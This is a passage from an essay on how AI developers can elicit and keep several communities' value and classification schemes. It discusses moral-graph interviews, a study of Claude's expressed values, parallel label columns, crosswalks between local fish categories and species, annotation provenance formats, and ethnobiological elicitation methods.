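Klingefjord and colleagues tried to avoid vague words by interviewing people. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, and each chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One was from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion and asked what she should do. The others were about a boy who wouldn't do his homework and the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

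The process had four steps:

- A chatbot running on GPT-4 asked what an AI should consider when answering. If someone replied with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made themselves, or about a person they admired, and what they or that person had paid attention to.
- GPT-4 turned the answers into a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to pay attention to. Participants could edit their cards until they were satisfied. The process then merged duplicates.
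- GPT-4 wrote short stories in which someone moved from one value to another. Participants judged whether the person had become wiser, and if most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second.
- PageRank, the method that Google first used to rank web pages, scored the values. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then D also gets some credit for A's win over B.

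The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the median participant took 15 minutes. Among participants, 97% arrived at a card and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place in the graph.

The cards can separate categories that share a name. For example, "honesty" could become one card about admitting the limits of one's evidence, another about choosing words that nobody will misread, and a third about saying what feels true to oneself. The raters who scored the same chatbot reply 1 and 5 for respect would probably have produced two different cards instead of two scores to be averaged.

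The method still fixes one category, "value", in advance. The researchers define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and finds worth attending to for their own sake. They treat "abortion is murder" as a slogan and look for the value behind it. But someone who says this may be making a claim about what a fetus is, and a card about helping the girl find wise mentors leaves that claim out. The researchers report that most conflicts between values were illusory and that only about 4% had to be left unresolved. Some of that agreement comes from the definition, which had already excluded the claims people were most likely to fight over.

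GPT-4 also had a lot of influence, because it wrote the cards and the stories, and the researchers told it to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by telling some participants the same story in reverse and asking if that change also seems wise.

Two other results are weaker than they look. Participants chose cards from other scenarios about as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the times they saw them). The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise, but vague cards would produce the same result. The researchers also report that PageRank can bring out expertise. The value expressed most often by women who had considered an abortion rose in the ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly under simple voting. This is encouraging, but it is only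 one value in one scenario. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, and they say it is unclear how well the interviews would work in countries such as Nigeria or China.

### A hierarchy from 3,307 values

Developers also look for values in existing conversations. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied Claude, the chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. Claude then described the values it had expressed in each, using one to four words per value. This produced 3,307 different values, from "helpfulness" to "filial piety".

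Claude had no list to choose from, so the collection began with open categories. A program then represented each value as a list of numbers and grouped similar ones together. A language model named the groups, removed duplicates and assigned each value to a group. The program repeated this process with the groups themselves, producing a hierarchy with levels of 266, 26 and five groups. The researchers then reviewed every group and rewrote names and descriptions that seemed unclear or wrong.

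The researchers had asked for five top-level groups, so that number was their choice rather than a result. They named the groups practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal. They report that practical values (31.4%) and epistemic values (22.2%) together made up over half of the values Claude expressed. That total depends on how the values are grouped, and a program asked for eight groups might have divided them quite differently.

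To protect privacy, the system removed any value that appeared in only one or a few conversations. This is reasonable, but it made values from small communities less likely to enter the hierarchy. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that short English keywords may underrepresent other cultures. If a Tzeltal speaker and a Swede both discussed duties to their parents, the system might label both conversations "family bonds".

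Human reviewers agreed with Claude's list of values in 98.8% of cases, but they checked only 80 conversations and, as with ImageNet, were judging suggested labels. Anthropic published the values and their frequencies, so anyone who dislikes the five groups can build others, but they can't recover the distinctions lost when Claude reduced a conversation to a few words.

### Keeping several sets of labels

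With labels for plants, animals or objects, a developer can often avoid choosing between schemes. The simplest way is to keep parallel label sets, with one column for the species, say, and another for the local name. A classifier can learn both at once by computing separate probabilities for each column and adding the losses:

*loss = −log p(species label) − log p(local label)*

The probabilities in each column add up to 1 separately, so a higher probability for "mullet" doesn't require a lower one for *saúna*. If nobody has given a photograph a local label, training leaves out the second term. A community could therefore label only a few thousand photographs in a collection of millions, though the classifier would be less reliable for local names with few examples.

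Parallel columns don't show how the schemes are related. For that, a developer needs a crosswalk, a table stating how each category in one scheme relates to those in another. This one matches five categories from Siribinha with those of biologists:

| Local category | Relation | Biologists' category | What else a search needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *gacici* | same as | one species of hawk | nothing |
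| small sandpipers | broader than | each of at least six species | the list of species |
| *saúna* | narrower than | a species of mullet | the size of each fish |
| *carregado* | overlaps with | the jack family | a villager's yes or no for each kind of fish |
| Caipora | none | none | a different sort of record |

(Two rows rest on assumptions. If people use *gacici* for several hawks, "same as" is wrong. If they consider every jack *carregado*, the category is broader than the family.)

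With this table and a set of species labels, a program can find every photograph of a *gacici* or a small sandpiper, and a biologist can look up which species a *saúna* belongs to. The program can't pick out the *saúna* from a set of mullet photographs, because it has no size data. It also can't identify which fish a woman who has just given birth should avoid. The overlap shows only that the family is a poor guide. A crosswalk also can't establish whether *carregado* fish really inflame wounds.

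Matching ten schemes directly with one another takes 45 crosswalks, one for each pair, while matching each scheme with the biologists' species takes only ten. But going through the species can lose how local categories relate to each other. If two villages each have a category narrower than the same mullet species, the categories could be identical, or one could be for small fish and the other for large ones. Both categories have the same relation to the species, so a program that matches them through it can't distinguish these cases.

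### Who gave the label, and within what framework?

A label is easier to interpret if the dataset records where it came from. *Situated Ground Truths* (Martinez Pandiani and Presutti, 2024) presents SituAnnotate, a format that links each label to the situation in which someone assigned it. The record can include the date, country, pay and dataset, the annotator's background, and the label's role, such as naming an object or an emotion. If the face labels from Argentina and Venezuela had come in this format, a later user could have seen that Latin American workers were applying a US company's racial categories.

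The format passed all 11 of its tests, each of which checked whether a database could answer a question such as "Who assigned this label?" But the test data covered one image, and the annotators were all computer programs, so the tests show only that the format can store and retrieve this information, not that people would supply it or that developers would use it. Martinez Pandiani and Presutti warn about the extra time, money and computing, and about privacy. In a village of 500 people, an annotator's age, religion and occupation could be enough to identify her. Developers can instead describe annotators as a group, but then nobody can tell which labels came from the same person. The format also records who answered, but not what that person would have said if the list had been different.

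Campos, D'Almeida and Campos (2026), in *A Formal Approach to Ontological Pluralism in Knowledge Representation through Framework-Mediated Classification*, address cases where classification schemes differ on what a thing fundamentally is. Their example is cassava, which is a plant in botany and a relative with a soul in the cosmology of the Ashaninka of the Amazon. They want to avoid recording the plant as a fact and the relative as a belief. They also want to avoid creating separate entries for "botanical cassava" and "Ashaninka cassava", as if people were talking about two different things.

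One database design draws on Two-Eyed Seeing, a principle from the Mi'kmaq, an Indigenous people of eastern Canada. It means seeing with the strengths of Indigenous knowledge from one eye and those of Western knowledge from the other, without ranking either higher. The database has a single entry for cassava that doesn't specify what kind of thing it is. Separate records, called classifications, link this entry to a type and to the framework that defines the type. One links cassava to "plant" within botany, and another links it to "relative" within Ashaninka cosmology. Users can look up which classifications exist for cassava and which framework each belongs to.

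This is harder in Wikidata, a public database that many programs use, because it stores information as short statements, such as "cassava is a plant", that programs tend to treat as true everywhere. Editors can attach a qualifier naming the framework, but a program that ignores qualifiers will still retrieve two conflicting statements. Campos and colleagues have not entered their example into Wikidata. They call it illustrative and say an accurate model would require dialogue with Indigenous communities.

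The design also assumes that everyone is classifying the same thing, which is philosophically debatable. Campos and colleagues cite the anthropologist Mario Blaser, who argues that "caribou" and the Innu word *atîku* refer to different, though related, things. If Blaser is right, a single entry isn't neutral, because it treats them as one thing. Most databases could still use a single entry, since people can usually agree on which animal they are pointing at, but the community should be able to object to the entry as well as to the labels.

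### A procedure from ethnobiology

Ethnobiologists already have a good order for this work. They first ask people what they recognise, then how they group those things, then check whether people agree with one another, and only then have them rate or label large numbers of items.

Suppose a developer is building a chatbot that gives food advice in Siribinha. Asking people first "What fish do you know?" will produce names, while starting with "What do you need to know about a fish before you serve it to someone who is ill?" is more likely to bring up *carregado*. People then sort the fish, or the reasons for serving them, and explain their piles. Sorting also helps find unnamed categories, as it did with Tzeltal plants. A consensus test then shows whether one list is enough. If it isn't, the developer can look for groups of people with their own lists or, if there are no stable groups, keep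 each person's answers separate.

The community first needs to decide what to leave out. In *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) propose a right to "productive non-recognition", under which a community may prefer that a system not recognise or record certain speech, for reasons of custom, privacy or resistance to surveillance. They also propose that communities keep the right to withdraw recordings, and that community evaluators, rather than an outside majority vote, settle disagreements about errors and write down their reasons. They have not tested this framework, which is for speech recognition.

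A community's right to withhold material is hard to build into software. A program that must recognise a sacred song to skip it needs examples of the song, which the community wanted to keep out. A field marked "withheld" reveals that the material exists. Switching off the recorder is safer. Withdrawing material also works much better before training than after it.

AI projects have tried most of these steps in some form:

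| Step | What people do | Use in AI work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set limits | decide what nobody may record | tested for drones in Kakadu; proposed for speech |
| Free listing | name things or reasons in their own words | partly tested, in the interviews for the moral graph and the added criteria in CoVal |
| Sorting | group the answers and explain the groups | tested in ethnobiology; in *Values in the Wild*, a program did the grouping |
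| Consensus test | answer separately, so that researchers can look for shared answer keys | tested on people's ratings and on language models' answers |
| Rating | apply the categories, or answer "doesn't fit" | ratings are routine; a "doesn't fit" answer that can change the list is a proposal |
| Revision | change the list after seeing new cases | tested in the news workshops; proposed for constitutions |

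None of these projects completed the whole sequence, so there is no evidence yet that it produces a better AI system than a careful developer's own list would. The steps also depend on one another. For example, if a language model rewords the free lists before anyone sorts them, people will be sorting the model's categories.

### What does this cost?

Small samples can miss categories. If one villager in ten uses a category and always mentions it, ten interviews have a 65% chance of revealing it. A 90% chance requires 22 interviews. People forget to mention things, so the sample should be larger still. It may also be unrepresentative. OpenAI's *democratic inputs to ai grant program update* reports that some of the teams it funded found online recruits more optimistic about AI, and that most had serious difficulty recruiting people with limited access to digital technology.

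The work is also tiring. Twenty fish make 1,140 possible triads, and a far shorter test tired people out in Siribinha. Sorting cards into piles works better for large sets. An interview by chatbot is cheaper than one by an anthropologist, but it introduces the chatbot's categories and leaves out people who don't use chatbots. A sensible compromise is to spend most of the time on subjects where categories are likely to differ.

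Open categories also make benchmark results harder to compare. If one community approves of 80% of a chatbot's answers by its own criteria, and another approves of 70% by different criteria, the chatbot hasn't necessarily served the second community worse. Developers can keep a fixed set of questions for comparing models and report the local results alongside those scores.

Some systems have to make one decision for everyone. A chatbot can explain *carregado* to one user and fat content to another, but a decision about whether to dam a river applies to everyone. So does a single constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the publicly written constitution governs the model even when the user disagreed with its principles. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest separate models or a vote for conflicts that their graph can't resolve, but separate models can't settle whether to build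 a dam.

The opposite danger is to give each group its own scheme and hold every member to it. A chatbot that assigned categories by address would talk about Caipora the same way to the old fisherman and his daughter-in-law, who disagree about it. An entry for "Ashaninka cosmology" could present one elder's account as the view of all Ashaninka people. Developers can reduce this risk by letting users choose a scheme for each question and by recording how many people in the community use each scheme. They should not infer the scheme from someone's ethnicity.

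### When is one shared scheme better?

A single scheme is better when people have to coordinate quickly, as in treating snakebites, or compare counts over time. It is also fine when people already share it, as the fishers in Wisconsin shared their names for fish. Sometimes a community wants the official category, as the fishers of Siribinha do when they complain about the law on *robalo branco*.

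Even then, a developer can keep the local label in another column if the community agrees. A developer who can't afford to collect many local labels should start with cases where the shared category would lead to the wrong action. For the chatbot in Siribinha, that means asking about *carregado* before asking how people group sandpipers.
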